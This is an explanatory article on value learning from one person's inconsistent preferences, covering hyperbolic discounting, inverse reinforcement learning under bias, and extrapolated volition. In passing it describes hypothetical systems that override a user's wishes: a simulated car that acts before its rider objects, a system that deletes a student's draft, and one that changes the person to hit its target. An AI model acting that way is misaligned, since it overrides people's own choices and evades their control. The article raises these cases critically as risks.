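# How value learning should handle one person's inconsistent preferences

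## What it means for one person's preferences to conflict

Value learning is a family of methods in which an AI system infers what a person wants from their behaviour, statements or ratings, and then acts on what it has inferred. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program infers goals that would explain a person's observed actions. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare pairs of a chatbot's answers, and developers fit a scoring function to the raters' choices, then train the chatbot to give answers that score well.

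These methods have trouble when the evidence about one person's preferences conflicts. For example, someone resolves at bedtime to get up and exercise, then stays in bed in the morning. *Cognitive Biases and AI Value Alignment* (Davey 2018), an interview with the AI researcher Owain Evans, gives a similar example about food: people want healthy meals when they are relaxed and greasy ones when they are stressed. Whoever builds a system to help such a person must decide what it should serve (its target), because neither the person's resolution nor their behavior settles that question.

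### Why the target is usually one utility function

A utility function assigns a number to every outcome, with higher numbers for the outcomes a person prefers. Researchers call it a reward function when it scores single steps. This way of describing people comes from economics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) recounts that in 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed to define preference by choice and leave out mental states. Few economists went that far, but the idea of revealed preference remained in use. A person's revealed preferences are the ones their choices would show if they always chose what they preferred.

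Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved in 1944 that a utility function can represent any ranking that satisfies a few axioms. One axiom, completeness, requires that, for any two options, the person either prefers one or is indifferent. Another, transitivity, requires that someone who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C. The best-known defence of transitivity is the money pump. A stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay ten cents to swap a stamp for one she prefers. After three swaps she has her original stamp back and is thirty cents poorer.

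Much of machine learning adopted this picture but added room for random mistakes. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) explains that in the usual model of human choice, the chance that a person picks an option rises exponentially with its expected utility, so people often choose good options and occasionally choose bad ones. But staying in bed every morning is a consistent pattern rather than a series of random mistakes, so more data will not average it out. A program using this model would infer that the person strongly likes staying in bed.

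Still, there is a good reason to keep the single function, which is that it is compact and ranks options nobody has yet compared. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who criticize the approach, concede that a bare list of a person's comparisons would take up enormous space and give little or no guidance in a new situation. Any replacement for the single function has to do better than such a list.

Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, tried to measure how common the assumption is. They read 94 papers on value alignment and judged that 87% used utility maximisation, openly or implicitly, and that 82% let preferences stand in for values. Their annotators agreed on about 85% of those judgements. They judged that 53% of the papers treated values as static, but the annotators agreed only 51% of the time on that question, so the figure is weak evidence. The sample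 is also skewed, because it consists of papers that cite four well-known works on training models from human preferences, a tradition in which maximising a reward is part of the method.

### Three conflicts that look alike

A stated preference is what a person says they want, in a survey, an instruction or a plan. Statements and behaviour can differ for ordinary reasons. According to *Alignment Revisited* (2025), statements tend to reflect ideals, intentions and what is respectable to say, while choices are made under constraints and trade-offs. Part of the difference arises because people have trouble putting their preferences into words. In the experiments of *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), people conveyed their preferences to an AI better by choosing than by writing them down. So a mismatch between what a person says and what they do does not establish that their preferences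 conflict.

A person may also answer inconsistently because she has no preference on the question. If a rater's answer changes from one day to the next because the question never meant much to her, she has no conflict to resolve. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) raises this concern about the ratings that developers collect. It reports that dropping only the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harm for nearly one in five prompts.

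A recurring reversal differs in that the preference flips each time temptation is near and flips back afterwards. O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999), in *Doing It Now or Later*, give an example from common observation. Suppose you must do seven hours of unpleasant work on April 1 or eight hours on April 15. In February, virtually everyone would choose the seven hours, but when April 1 comes, most people are apt to put the work off. Both preferences are sincere, and both can show up in choices, since a person who could sign up in February would sign up for April 1. Trusting what people do over what they say therefore doesn't resolve a recurring reversal, because their choices also conflict with each other.

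A change in what a person wants is lasting if it does not reverse. *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (Strotz, 1955), which founded much of this subject, distinguishes lasting changes from ones that reverse. The economist Robert Strotz supposed that some people learn thrift so thoroughly as children that their tastes change, while others learn only to behave thriftily and occasionally lapse into "splurges, binges, and extravagances". Both groups may behave the same way for months at a time.

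Anyone who builds a system to help people needs to distinguish a lasting change in preference from a recurring reversal. After a lasting change, the person no longer holds the old preference, and the system should not be assumed to help them by continuing to act on it. After a recurring reversal, the old preference will soon return. An observer cannot tell which has happened from a single switch, and has to watch the person several times, at different distances from the temptation. One smoker can have all three conflicts: he praises abstinence to his doctor while buying cigarettes, regrets each evening's smoking the next morning, and at fifty permanently loses the desire to smoke.

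### Why preferences reverse as rewards come near

Recurring reversals have a simple mathematical description. Suppose a person values a reward of size A, due after a delay D, at

A / (1 + kD)

where k measures impatience. This is hyperbolic discounting. Take k = 1 per day and a choice between 100 on some date and 110 a day later.

| Days until the 100 is due | Present value of the 100 | Present value of the 110 |
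|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3.23 | 3.44 |
| 9 | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| 1 | 50.00 | 36.67 |
| 0 | 100.00 | 55.00 |

A month ahead, the person prefers to wait for the 110. Nine days ahead, they value the two rewards equally. After that they prefer the 100, and on the day itself they value it nearly twice as much as the 110. The rewards have not changed, and the person has learned nothing new. The switch comes 10 − 1/k days ahead, so someone with k = 0.2 switches five days ahead. Someone with k below 0.1 always waits for the 110, so hyperbolic discounting can produce reversals but does not do so in every choice.

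Exponential discounting never produces preference reversals. Under it, a reward of A after D days is worth A × γ^D, where γ is a fixed daily discount factor. The value of the later 110 divided by the value of the earlier 100 is then 1.1 × γ, whatever the delay. With γ = 0.95 the ratio is 1.045, so the person always waits for the 110. With γ = 0.9 it is 0.99, so the person always takes the 100. Such a person may be very impatient, but their ranking doesn't change as the rewards get closer. Under the hyperbolic formula the ratio is 1.1 × (1 + D)/(2 + D), which rises from 0.55 at no delay towards 1.1 at long delays. It equals 1 at D = 9, so the person prefers the 100 when it is less than nine days away and the 110 when it is further off.

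Strotz had asked the general question of whether someone who plans how to spread consumption over time would keep to the plan on reconsidering it later, if everything had gone as expected. The answer depends partly on why the person gives a future date the weight they do. In Strotz's example, I may look forward to champagne on September 26 because it is my birthday, or I may give the date less weight because it is far off. The birthday's importance stays the same as the day approaches, but the weight that depends on distance changes. Strotz proved that a plan is safe from later revision only if the person discounts all future dates at one constant rate, which is called exponential discounting. At a constant rate, the weight of 1957 relative to 1958 is the same in 1956 as in 1957, so a person who decides again makes the same choice.

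Strotz thought only that most people are born overvaluing what is near, and the hyperbolic curve came later. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) cites many behavioural studies in which hyperbolic discounting describes people better than exponential discounting does. Many economists instead use the simpler quasi-hyperbolic, or beta-delta, form, which discounts the future at a constant rate (delta) and then multiplies everything later than the present by a further fraction (beta).

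### Naive and sophisticated agents

Naive agents don't foresee their own preference reversals, so they plan as though their current preferences will last, while sophisticated agents foresee the reversals and plan around them.

Skalse and Abate illustrate the difference with an agent deciding whether to join a gym. Joining has a reward of −1, exercising −16 and the resulting benefits 30, each one step after the last, and the agent discounts hyperbolically with k = 1. Before joining, it values the whole sequence at −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, so it prefers to join. Once inside, it values exercising at −16 + 15 = −1, so it prefers to go home. A naive agent therefore buys a membership and never exercises, while a sophisticated agent foresees that it wouldn't exercise and doesn't join. Skalse and Abate add a resolute agent, which joins and exercises because that was its plan.

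Foreseeing one's own future choices can lead to a worse outcome. O'Donoghue and Rabin describe someone with a coupon for one film on any of four Saturdays. The films get better each week and are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13, but this person counts anything in the future at half its value. If he is naive, he plans to wait for the last film but goes on the third Saturday, because 8 now beats half of 13. If he is sophisticated, he knows he would go on the third Saturday, so waiting on the second is worth only half of 8, which is less than the 5 on offer. He therefore expects to go on the second Saturday, which makes waiting on the first worth only half of 5, so he goes on the first and sees the worst film. An observer who inferred his tastes from that choice alone would wrongly conclude that he likes mediocre films.

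The three gym-goers illustrate the difficulty for value learning, since they want the same things but behave in three different ways. Skalse and Abate proved the stronger result that, even with unlimited observations and a correct model of how the person discounts, many different reward functions fit the behaviour equally well. Some of these functions lead to different actions when a system uses them to plan with ordinary exponential discounting. The theorem covers only behaviour, so statements or other evidence might still narrow the possibilities. But an algorithm that infers preferences from choices needs additional assumptions.

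Real people seem to be only partly aware of their future self-control problems. O'Donoghue and Rabin point to Christmas clubs, which are savings schemes for the holiday season, and to alcohol clinics. These are commitment devices, arrangements by which people restrict or penalise their own later choices, and they are useful only to someone who expects to weaken. Yet the same people keep predicting that tomorrow they will have the willpower they lacked today. Writers on self-control often describe this as a struggle, or even as bargaining, between a person's successive selves. "Selves" here is shorthand for one person at different times or in different states, not literally separate agents.

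### One target, or the conflict itself

A designer who accepts that the conflict is real can either extrapolate from the person's preferences or represent the conflict. Extrapolating means computing what the person would want with more information, more reflection or less bias, and serving that. Representing the conflict means keeping the competing preferences in the model without reducing them to one ranking.

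Strotz asked which date's wishes should count if a person's wishes are to be sovereign. He compared a person over time to a family of brothers in which the eldest controls the estate, dies within the year and hands control to the next. On that view, a person's wishes are no better defined than a family's, and Strotz concluded that consumer sovereignty has no meaning here. As a practical matter, he still suggested trusting people to divide things among future dates, so long as none of those dates is close.

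O'Donoghue and Rabin take a similar view. They judge a person's welfare from an imaginary moment before the first decision, weighting all later periods equally. They considered a stricter test, which ranks one course above another only if the person prefers it at every moment. They found it too strict, because a contrary preference at a single moment can block a ranking that fits the person's preferences at nearly all the others. The long-run view is a modest form of extrapolation, while the stricter test leaves the conflict unresolved and often gives no answer.

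A person's calm, distant view should not always take priority, because someone deciding from a distance is less tempted but may also know less. Strotz thought uncertainty about future tastes and opportunities was the main reason people do not bind themselves more often. Evans, in Davey's interview, gives a harder case: you have promised to clean the house, but a friend invites you to a party and you cannot resist. This could be a bias, or you could value living for the moment, and Evans thought behaviour alone often cannot settle which. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes gaps in a person's ranking that reflection might fill in exactly one way, in several ways, or not at all. Conflicts plausibly divide the same way. Extrapolation is safest when reflection can settle a conflict in only one way, and when there are several ways, the designer will be the one choosing among them.

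A model of a person's preferences should at least predict their behaviour, since a model that cannot forecast the next lapse is probably wrong about the person. But predictive accuracy will not decide between a model with one utility function and hyperbolic discounting and a model with two competing sets of preferences, because both can forecast a reversal.

The person's own endorsement counts for more, and it can draw on meta-preferences, which are preferences about one's own preferences, such as a smoker's wish not to want cigarettes. But endorsement may also vary with the time of day, so approval that a person gives both in the evening and the next morning counts for more than approval given at only one of those times.

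Resistance to manipulation matters because others can exploit preference reversals. Suppose a naive person with k = 1 holds a claim to 100 in thirty days. Today he will pay a small fee to exchange it for 110 in thirty-one days, and on the thirtieth day he will pay again to change back. He has then paid two fees and is left with the 100 he started with. A system that always serves his current preference lets anyone who controls the timing of offers exploit him. Extrapolation prevents this, but whoever defines the "better conditions" can present their own preferences as the person's. Lasting change adds the danger that a system might meet its target by altering the person.

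Finally, a model of a person's preferences has to give usable guidance on decisions such as where to get dinner tonight. A utility function always yields a choice of restaurant, even when the person has no settled view. A model that keeps both preferences needs a further rule for what to do when they conflict. The rule could be to ask the person, put the decision off, or act only where the preferences agree.

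## Inferring one utility function from inconsistent choices: the restaurant experiment

A designer can keep a single utility function despite a person's reversals by putting the inconsistency in the model of how that person turns wants into actions. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) applies this approach to people walking to lunch. The map is a small grid with a vegetarian cafe, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut shop. One walker, Alice, takes the shortest route towards the cafe, but it leads past one of the doughnut branches, and she goes in and eats there.

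Alice's walk doesn't fit a simple preference for either the cafe or doughnuts. If she wanted the cafe, she should have kept going, and if she wanted doughnuts, there was a branch closer to where she started. A second walker, Beth, has similar tastes but reaches the cafe by a longer route that avoids the doughnuts. The usual model allows only random mistakes, so it has to treat both walks as noise. Evans and colleagues explain them with hyperbolic discounting, in which Alice is naive about her future preference reversals and Beth is sophisticated enough to anticipate hers.

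### How the model turns preferences into a walk

Every walker in the model follows the usual rule for noisy choice, known as softmax. For a walker who discounts, the expected utility of an action a in situation s also depends on a delay d, the number of steps until she would take it:

C(a; s, d) ∝ exp(α × EU(a; s, d))

EU(a; s, d) = U(s, a) / (1 + kd) + the expected value of EU(a′; s′, d + 1)

C is the probability of choosing the action and U is the utility function that the observer wants to learn. The constant k sets how steeply the walker discounts. The constant α sets how reliably she picks the best option. At α = 0 she chooses at random, and she makes fewer mistakes as α grows.

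The second line is a recursion. Its first term is the utility of the action itself, reduced for delay, and its second is the utility the walker expects from the rest of the walk, starting from the next situation s′. To compute the second term, she must predict her own next action, a′. The formulas for the naive and sophisticated walkers differ only in this prediction. The naive walker uses C(s′, d + 1), as if her later self will see the options from today's distance, while the sophisticated walker uses C(s′, 0), which is how she will see them when she gets there.

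To see how much follows from that one term, suppose a doughnut is worth 10 and the cafe 24, with k = 1 and no noise. The nearer doughnut branch is four steps from the start, the farther one is five, and the cafe is seven.

| Where Alice stands | Nearer branch | Second branch | Cafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10/5 = 2.00 | 10/6 = 1.67 | 24/8 = 3.00 |
| One step before the second branch | behind her | 10/2 = 5.00 | 24/4 = 6.00 |
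| At its door | behind her | 10/1 = 10.00 | 24/3 = 8.00 |

At the start, Alice predicts her choice at the door by comparing 1.67 with 3.00, so she expects to walk on. At the door she compares 10 with 8 and goes in. Beth predicts her choice at the door by comparing 10 with 8 before she sets out, so she knows that the short route would end in a doughnut worth only 1.67 to her now. She then compares the nearer branch, worth 2.00, with a nine-step detour to the cafe, worth 24/10 = 2.40, and takes the detour.

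An observer who sees the walks has to work backward from them to the walker. Evans and colleagues describe a walker by her utilities, her beliefs about which restaurants are open, her type (no discounting, naive or sophisticated), and the constants k and α. They start with a uniform prior over each of these within fixed limits and apply Bayes' rule, which multiplies the prior probability of each possible walker by the probability that she would make the observed moves. They do this for every combination on a grid of values, which gives a joint distribution over preferences, beliefs and biases.

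The observer has to infer the unknowns jointly because different combinations of them can explain the same choice. In the example, if the observer knows that a doughnut is worth 10 and that k is 1, Alice's walk implies that the cafe is worth between 16 and 30. Below 16 she would have gone to the nearer doughnut branch, and above 30 she would have walked past the second one. A different k would change these limits. The full model also has to include the possibilities that Alice was careless or did not know that the nearer branch was open.

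### What the model and fifty people concluded

In three episodes, the same walker ate doughnuts twice and reached the cafe once, by Beth's long route. A model without time inconsistency inferred that she preferred doughnuts and treated the detour as noise. The model of Evans and colleagues gave a probability of 0.59 (95% interval ±0.05) that she preferred the cafe. The detour outweighed the two doughnut lunches because someone who prefers doughnuts has little reason to go out of her way to avoid them.

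A probability of 0.59 is still a weak conclusion, and it depends on the prior, since it rose when Evans and colleagues assigned a lower prior probability to very noisy walkers. Anyone who built an assistant on this evidence should expect it to be wrong about the walker's preference about four times in ten, even if every assumption in the model held.

To check the model, Evans and colleagues showed the same three episodes to 50 people and asked which restaurant the walker preferred. Of these, 27 (54%) chose the cafe. Evans and colleagues report a 95% interval of plus or minus 7 points, but with 50 subjects that is about one standard error, and a 95% interval would be about twice as wide. Either interval includes an even split. The subjects clearly did not all follow the rule that the most frequent choice is the preferred one, but the result doesn't rule out guessing. The closeness of 54% to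 0.59 is also limited support for the model, because 54% is a share of people and 0.59 is a degree of confidence.

The other two experiments tested how people explain a single walk. In the first, 120 people in two groups saw either Alice's walk or Beth's and rated four explanations from 1 to 3. The highest-rated explanation for Alice's walk was that she gave in to temptation, and for Beth's that she avoided it. However, the participants had already seen two episodes that suggested a preference for the cafe, and they knew that the walker had accurate information. The experiment therefore shows that people recognise temptation once they have evidence of what someone prefers, but it gives little evidence that they can work out the preference from a lapse.

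The second experiment gave 31 people Alice's walk and 40 people Beth's, with no earlier episodes and no assurance that the walker knew which restaurants were open. The subjects wrote their own explanations, which Evans and colleagues sorted into four categories. This time ordinary explanations were more common than temptation. Subjects suggested that Alice either hadn't known about the nearer branch or preferred the second one, and that Beth had been heading for the noodle shop and found it closed. The model ranked the explanations similarly, with the same top three for each walk. It gave temptation a low score because temptation produces these walks only within a narrow range of utilities, such as 16 to 30 in the example above.

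All three experiments used onlookers' judgements of what a fictional walker wanted as the standard. Evans and colleagues justify this by saying that people are good at reading one another's preferences in simple, familiar settings, but they list finding a better standard as a priority for later work.

### Why the cafe counts as the real preference

Alice prefers the cafe at the start and doughnuts at the door. The model equates her preferences with the undiscounted utilities, 24 for the cafe and 10 for the doughnuts, so it infers that she prefers the cafe. It represents k as a fault in how she pursues those preferences. In slides for a talk about the work, Evans and colleagues list time inconsistency as a human bias and say that one aim is a system that "can help humans overcome biases".

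No choice by Alice could support or refute that classification. Suppose a second analyst uses the same formulas but holds that Alice wants, at any moment, whatever has the highest discounted value for her then. Both analysts would predict the same walks. They would disagree only when building an assistant, because the first would steer Alice past the doughnut shop and the second would let her in.

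The undiscounted ranking can also contradict every preference Alice has during the walk. As both restaurants get further away, the ratio of their discounted values approaches the ratio of their undiscounted ones, so the undiscounted ranking is in effect the one Alice would have if she were infinitely far from lunch. If the cafe's value is lowered to 14, Alice goes straight to the nearer branch, since 10/5 is more than 14/8. She never prefers the cafe on this walk, and would have preferred it only if she had been asked at least three steps further back. Yet because 14 is more than 10, a system that had learned her utilities perfectly would take her to the cafe.

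There are good reasons to side with the distant view in some cases. Evans and colleagues begin with someone who smokes every day but wishes to quit and regrets smoking. Few people would say that this person's smoking shows what they value, but that judgment rests on the wish and the regret. The model uses only choices as data, so it would treat a smoker who regrets nothing in the same way.

*Best-Response Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Bayes-adaptive POMDPs for Centaurs* (Çelikok, Oliehoek and Kaski, 2022) simulates what happens when a machine acts on the distant view. In the paper, a "centaur" is a human and a machine that make decisions as one. The human is much like Alice, but she rides in a self-driving car and has asked it to take her to the nearest vegan restaurant because she wants to eat healthily. At each step the car proposes a move, which she can accept or override. She dislikes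 overriding, so she does it only when, after her own discounting, the move seems worse to her than having to override it. The car has to learn from her actions how steeply she discounts and how much she dislikes overriding.

When the penalty for overriding the car was 0.2 or less, a human who discounted steeply stopped it and got her doughnut. When the penalty was 0.4 or more, the car drove straight past the shop. Between those values, the car first tried the direct route and she overrode it. In later episodes it used Beth's strategy, which this human doesn't think of herself, and turned off early onto a detour two steps longer. She let it do so because, at that distance, the doughnut didn't tempt her enough to make overriding worthwhile.

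Çelikok and colleagues report that the detour greatly improved the human's outcome, but they measured the outcome by the undiscounted sum of rewards, so the detour was bound to count as an improvement. The car's intervention is better justified than the restaurant model's was, because she instructed the car and can refuse any move. Still, the car succeeds by acting before she cares enough to object. The simulated car also takes her ranking of the restaurants as certain. If she had permanently gone off vegan food, it would have attributed her overrides to steep discounting or a low cost of overriding, and it could not have learned that she now wanted something else.

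### Three other readings of the same walk

In summarising this line of work, Evans (2017) claimed that true preferences "can be recovered" by modifying inverse reinforcement learning. That is correct for simulated people who choose in the way the modified algorithm assumes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, examined what an observer can recover without assuming in advance how a person plans.

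They divide a person into a reward function R and a planner p. The planner is any rule that takes a reward function and returns a policy, which specifies what the person would do in every situation. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the observed policy π if p(R) = π. Their first theorem states that for any policy and any reward function, some planner makes the two compatible. The one-line proof is to choose the planner that returns π for every reward function. Three (p, R) pairs fit everything Alice does.

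| Reading of Alice | Her reward function | Her planner | What an assistant serving that reward would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 0 for everything | Makes these moves whatever the reward | Anything, since no outcome is better than another |
| Perfectly rational | 1 for each move she makes, 0 for any other | Picks the move with the highest reward | Repeat her walk to the doughnut shop |
| Perverse | −1 for each move she makes, 0 for any other | Picks the move with the lowest reward | Avoid every move she would make |

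More observation will not help, because each reading contains her whole policy and so predicts her perfectly on every street. Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows the full policy. They also draw on an earlier theorem about corrupted rewards, which concerns an assistant's regret, the value it loses by not acting optimally. Whatever an assistant does without knowing her reward function, there is some possible reward function under which its regret is at least half of the worst possible.

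Preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do when several fit, does not single out one of the three readings. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Applying the planner to the reward yields the policy, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. Each of the three readings needs only the policy and a few extra lines of code, so all of them are close to the minimum. Simplicity also fails to separate any sensible reading from its opposite, because negating both the planner and the reward gives a pair that also fits and adds almost nothing to the program's length.

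These results hold for programming languages in which the basic operations are short, which seems a mild condition. The claim that the reading we would consider reasonable is more complex than the three in the table is a conjecture. The argument is that a reasonable reading has to include a lot of detail about human error, such as why irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. That is plausible, but the perverse twin is enough to make the case against relying on simplicity, even if the conjecture is false.

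Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that any method needs normative assumptions about what counts as a reasonable goal or a near-rational way of pursuing it, and that observation cannot supply these assumptions. Evans and colleagues make theirs when they allow only softmax walkers who either don't discount or discount hyperbolically, which rules out the perverse Alice before the first observation. Armstrong and Mindermann also point out that people often agree about one another's irrationality, and infer that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation. If so, agreement between the model and its subjects in the human experiments suggests that the programmers built in assumptions that the subjects share, but it does not show that those assumptions are true of Alice.

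Nobody will build an assistant on the theory that Alice hates everything she does, and modest assumptions rule it out. It is harder to tell whether she is a cafe-lover who gives in to temptation or a spontaneous person who likes to change her plans. Both explanations are reasonable, so assuming that people are roughly rational isn't enough to decide between them.

One possible solution is to look at how a person decides as well as what she does. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player who calls a bet. She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that her opponent's hand is weak. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and think, based on his confidence, that his hand is strong. The calculations behind the call differ, so an observer who could read them could tell which she wanted. To read a human's calculations, the observer would first have to work out what the states in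 her brain represent.

### What remains uncertain when the bias is known

Suppose the observer somehow knows that Alice is naive and that k is 1. The theorem of Skalse and Abate implies that her behaviour still doesn't determine her utilities, and this ambiguity affects the target. For example, suppose Alice is at the door of the doughnut shop, the cafe is one step further on, and her choices show that she values a doughnut at 10 and walking on at 8. She might get nothing from the step itself and value the cafe at 16, since 16/2 = 8. Or she might value the step at 7 and the cafe at only 2, since 7 + 2/2 = 8. She would behave identically in both cases, at any level of noise. But without discounting, walking on is worth 16 in the first case and 9 in the second, so a system that corrects for her impatience should take her to the cafe in the first case and to the doughnut shop in the second.

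Skalse and Abate prove that this problem arises in any finite task where the person has some control over where she ends up, whenever the system discounts the very next step at a different rate from hers. A system that corrects for hyperbolic discounting does discount that step differently. Evans and colleagues avoid the second reading of Alice by attaching the utilities to the restaurants. This makes sense for lunch, but it would make less sense for activities such as exercise or study, where people may care as much about the process as about the result.

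An observer who assumes the wrong bias faces a worse problem. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline after several late nights. The student underestimated the work, but a system that assumed hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys writing through the night, and delete the draft so that they can do it again.

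Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data instead of assuming one. They trained a neural network to imitate how simulated people moved around a 14-by-14 grid, then used it to infer what those people wanted. Because of Armstrong and Mindermann's result, they needed more than the observed behavior. One version of the method received the true rewards for 7,000 of the 8,000 tasks. The other received no rewards and started from a network trained to imitate a perfect planner, on the assumption that people are close to rational. They scored each method by the share of the maximum reward a system would obtain by acting on the inferred rewards.

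Averaged over twelve kinds of simulated people, the first version scored 89.5% and the second about 86%. The same network scored 80% when trained to assume noisy rationality and 67% when trained to assume perfect rationality. Removing the rational starting point without replacing it lowered the score to about 3%, as one would expect if the data cannot separate the planner from the reward.

Shah and colleagues were nonetheless pessimistic, because the network was an imprecise planner. For a perfectly rational person, an exact planning algorithm obtained 98.1% and the two learned versions about 87% and 86%. The results for naive hyperbolic discounters were more mixed. If the discounter made no random errors, the exact algorithm obtained 96.1% even though it wrongly assumed rationality, compared with 91.1% for the version with known rewards. When the discounter also made random errors, the exact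 algorithm fell to 47.7%, while the learned planner obtained 98.5%. Real people are noisy as well as biased, so the comparison with random errors seems more relevant. But for a real person, there is no set of 7,000 tasks in which their preferences are already known.

Irrational behaviour can also be more informative than rational behaviour. In the example with the doughnut at 10, a walker who never discounts and goes straight to the cafe shows only that the cafe is worth more than 10 to her. Alice's lapse shows that its value is between 16 and 30, if the observer knows k. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) found the same effect in several simulated settings. In one, a driver merges into traffic, and the observer tries to infer which of four sets of priorities the driver has. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged similarly whatever their priorities, so the observer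 learned almost nothing. Those who planned only three steps ahead behaved differently if they cared a lot about speed, so the observer's uncertainty fell by half.

That benefit depends on having the right model of the bias. When the observer treated a biased person as merely noisy, its conclusions could be worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its prior. A model with the right kind of bias but the wrong strength was often good enough. This supports Evans and colleagues' decision to model naive and sophisticated discounting explicitly, even though nobody knows a given walker's k.

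Both sets of simulations assume that a person has an underlying utility function, a limitation that more data would not remove. Chan and colleagues used simulated people because there is no independent record of a real person's reward function to compare an inference with. If experimenters misunderstood their real subjects' biases, they would also misread the subjects' reports and never find out. In a simulation, the programmer specifies the true preferences before adding the bias, so the experiments can show how well an algorithm recovers an underlying utility function when there is one.

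### Whether there is anyone underneath the bias

The economists Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden criticised that assumption in 2016. They objected to behavioural economists who document people's mistakes and then try to "purify" their preferences by subtracting the mistakes. They argued that this method treats a person as a perfectly rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell, and that nothing in psychology supports this model. Someone with flawless reasoning and full information might still want cake when it is in front of her and fruit when it isn't, because she can reason correctly without ignoring how the food is displayed. On this view, if Alice's utilities are defined as what would remain without her impatience, they may not exist.

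The philosopher Daniel Hausman, whose work they had criticised, replied in the same year that purifying preferences does not commit anyone to believing in an inner agent. He argued that economists consult preferences because people are often good judges of what will benefit them. When there is reason to think that someone has misjudged through ignorance or inattention, it makes sense to correct for it. The corrected preference is a better estimate of what is good for the person, and economists need not claim that she held it all along.

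Hausman's reply justifies the practice but creates a problem for value learning. If the utility function estimates what is good for Alice, then an assistant that takes her to the cafe is acting on a judgement about her welfare. That judgement needs evidence such as her health or how she feels about the lunch afterwards, and her route through the streets is weak evidence for it. If the designer instead says that the assistant serves what Alice herself wants, the objection of Infante and colleagues applies in full, because at the door she wants a doughnut and is not mistaken about what a doughnut is.

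The two positions could lead to different treatment of two walkers with identical records. One says after lunch, and again the next morning, that she wishes something had stopped her. The other says she enjoyed the doughnut and would do the same again. Hausman's approach lets a designer correct for the first walker's impatience and leave the second alone. The restaurant model receives only their routes, so it would infer the same utilities for both and send both to the cafe.

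## Extrapolated volition: what one person would want if better informed

If someone regrets eating a doughnut, her regret is some evidence of what she would have chosen had she known how she would feel that afternoon. Extrapolation makes that hypothetical choice the target of value learning. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), the best-known version in AI safety, proposes that an extremely powerful AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were. The proposal concerns all of humanity, but its procedure begins with a model of each person's mind, and a designer could apply that part to one person.

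### Fred and the two boxes

Fred wants a diamond. It is in box B, but he guesses that it is in box A and asks for box A. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's decision is box A and his volition is box B. Yudkowsky gives four reasons for thinking that a helper who hands over box A has not helped:

- Fred will be disappointed when he opens it.
- He will wish he had chosen box B, whereas with box B he would have been satisfied.
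- He wanted the box with the diamond, and asked for box A only because he thought it was that box.
- If he had known where the diamond was, he would have asked for box B.

The four reasons lead to the same conclusion about Fred, but not about Alice. She got the doughnut she asked for, though she may be disappointed afterwards and wish she had walked on. To work out what Fred would want, a system only has to replace one false belief. Alice was not wrong about any fact, so the system has to decide what else about her to change.

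Knowing Fred's volition also doesn't settle how to help him. Yudkowsky notes that a helper could advise him, let him look inside, hand him box B, secretly move the diamond to box A, burn box A, or let him learn from the mistake.

### What the extrapolation changes

"Knew more" covers cases like the diamond. "Thought faster" covers conclusions the person would reach with more time or intelligence, such as a simpler way to get a banana than the ropes and sticks they planned to use. "Had grown up farther together" adds the influence of other people, so that the system does not model someone thinking in isolation.

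When a person is in conflict, the most important condition is that they be more the person they wished they were. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred has decided to kill Steve, and says that Steve hurts people and someone has to stop him. An AI that can read Fred's mind finds that he really hates Steve and has made up the justification. It also finds that Fred believes hatred is never a reason to kill, and that he hopes to become someone who hates nobody, a hope that will probably grow stronger. When the AI reduces the hatred in its model of Fred, the modelled Fred is horrified at the plan. Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition.

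The method works here because Fred's meta-preferences all agree. He wishes he did not hate, and no part of him wishes he hated more. A smoker who wants to be rid of the craving is in a similar position.

Yudkowsky proposed three rough measures of how far to trust an extrapolation. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. They would readily agree with a result at short distance, need long education and argument to accept one at medium distance, and find one at long distance incomprehensible. Spread is how unpredictable the result is, as when the best forecast is a 30% chance that someone will want a banana tomorrow. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when someone would not want the banana once they had it but would complain if they didn't get it.

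Yudkowsky thought that in everyday life nobody should extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond a short distance, because people are bad at it and too fond of interfering for others' good. He allowed a powerful AI to go further, but wanted distance and spread to weaken its reasons for acting more than its reasons for holding back. Suppose there is an 80% chance that someone's remote future self would treasure cheesecake for reasons nobody can now understand. That may justify stopping people from destroying cheesecakes, but not filling anyone's life with them. Later in the same document he demoted these rules, because they might make it too hard to correct the programmers' first design.

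### Whether extrapolation removes a person's contradictions

Yudkowsky used "coherent" mainly to describe agreement among people, rather than consistency within one person. He defined coherence as strong agreement among many people's extrapolated volitions, on matters where those volitions are free of muddle and spread. A person's contradictions therefore weaken her contribution to the result, and the procedure is not guaranteed to remove them. LessWrong's page on *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* quotes him as saying that one person's extrapolated volition need not be coherent, and that an AI should act only on the parts that are.

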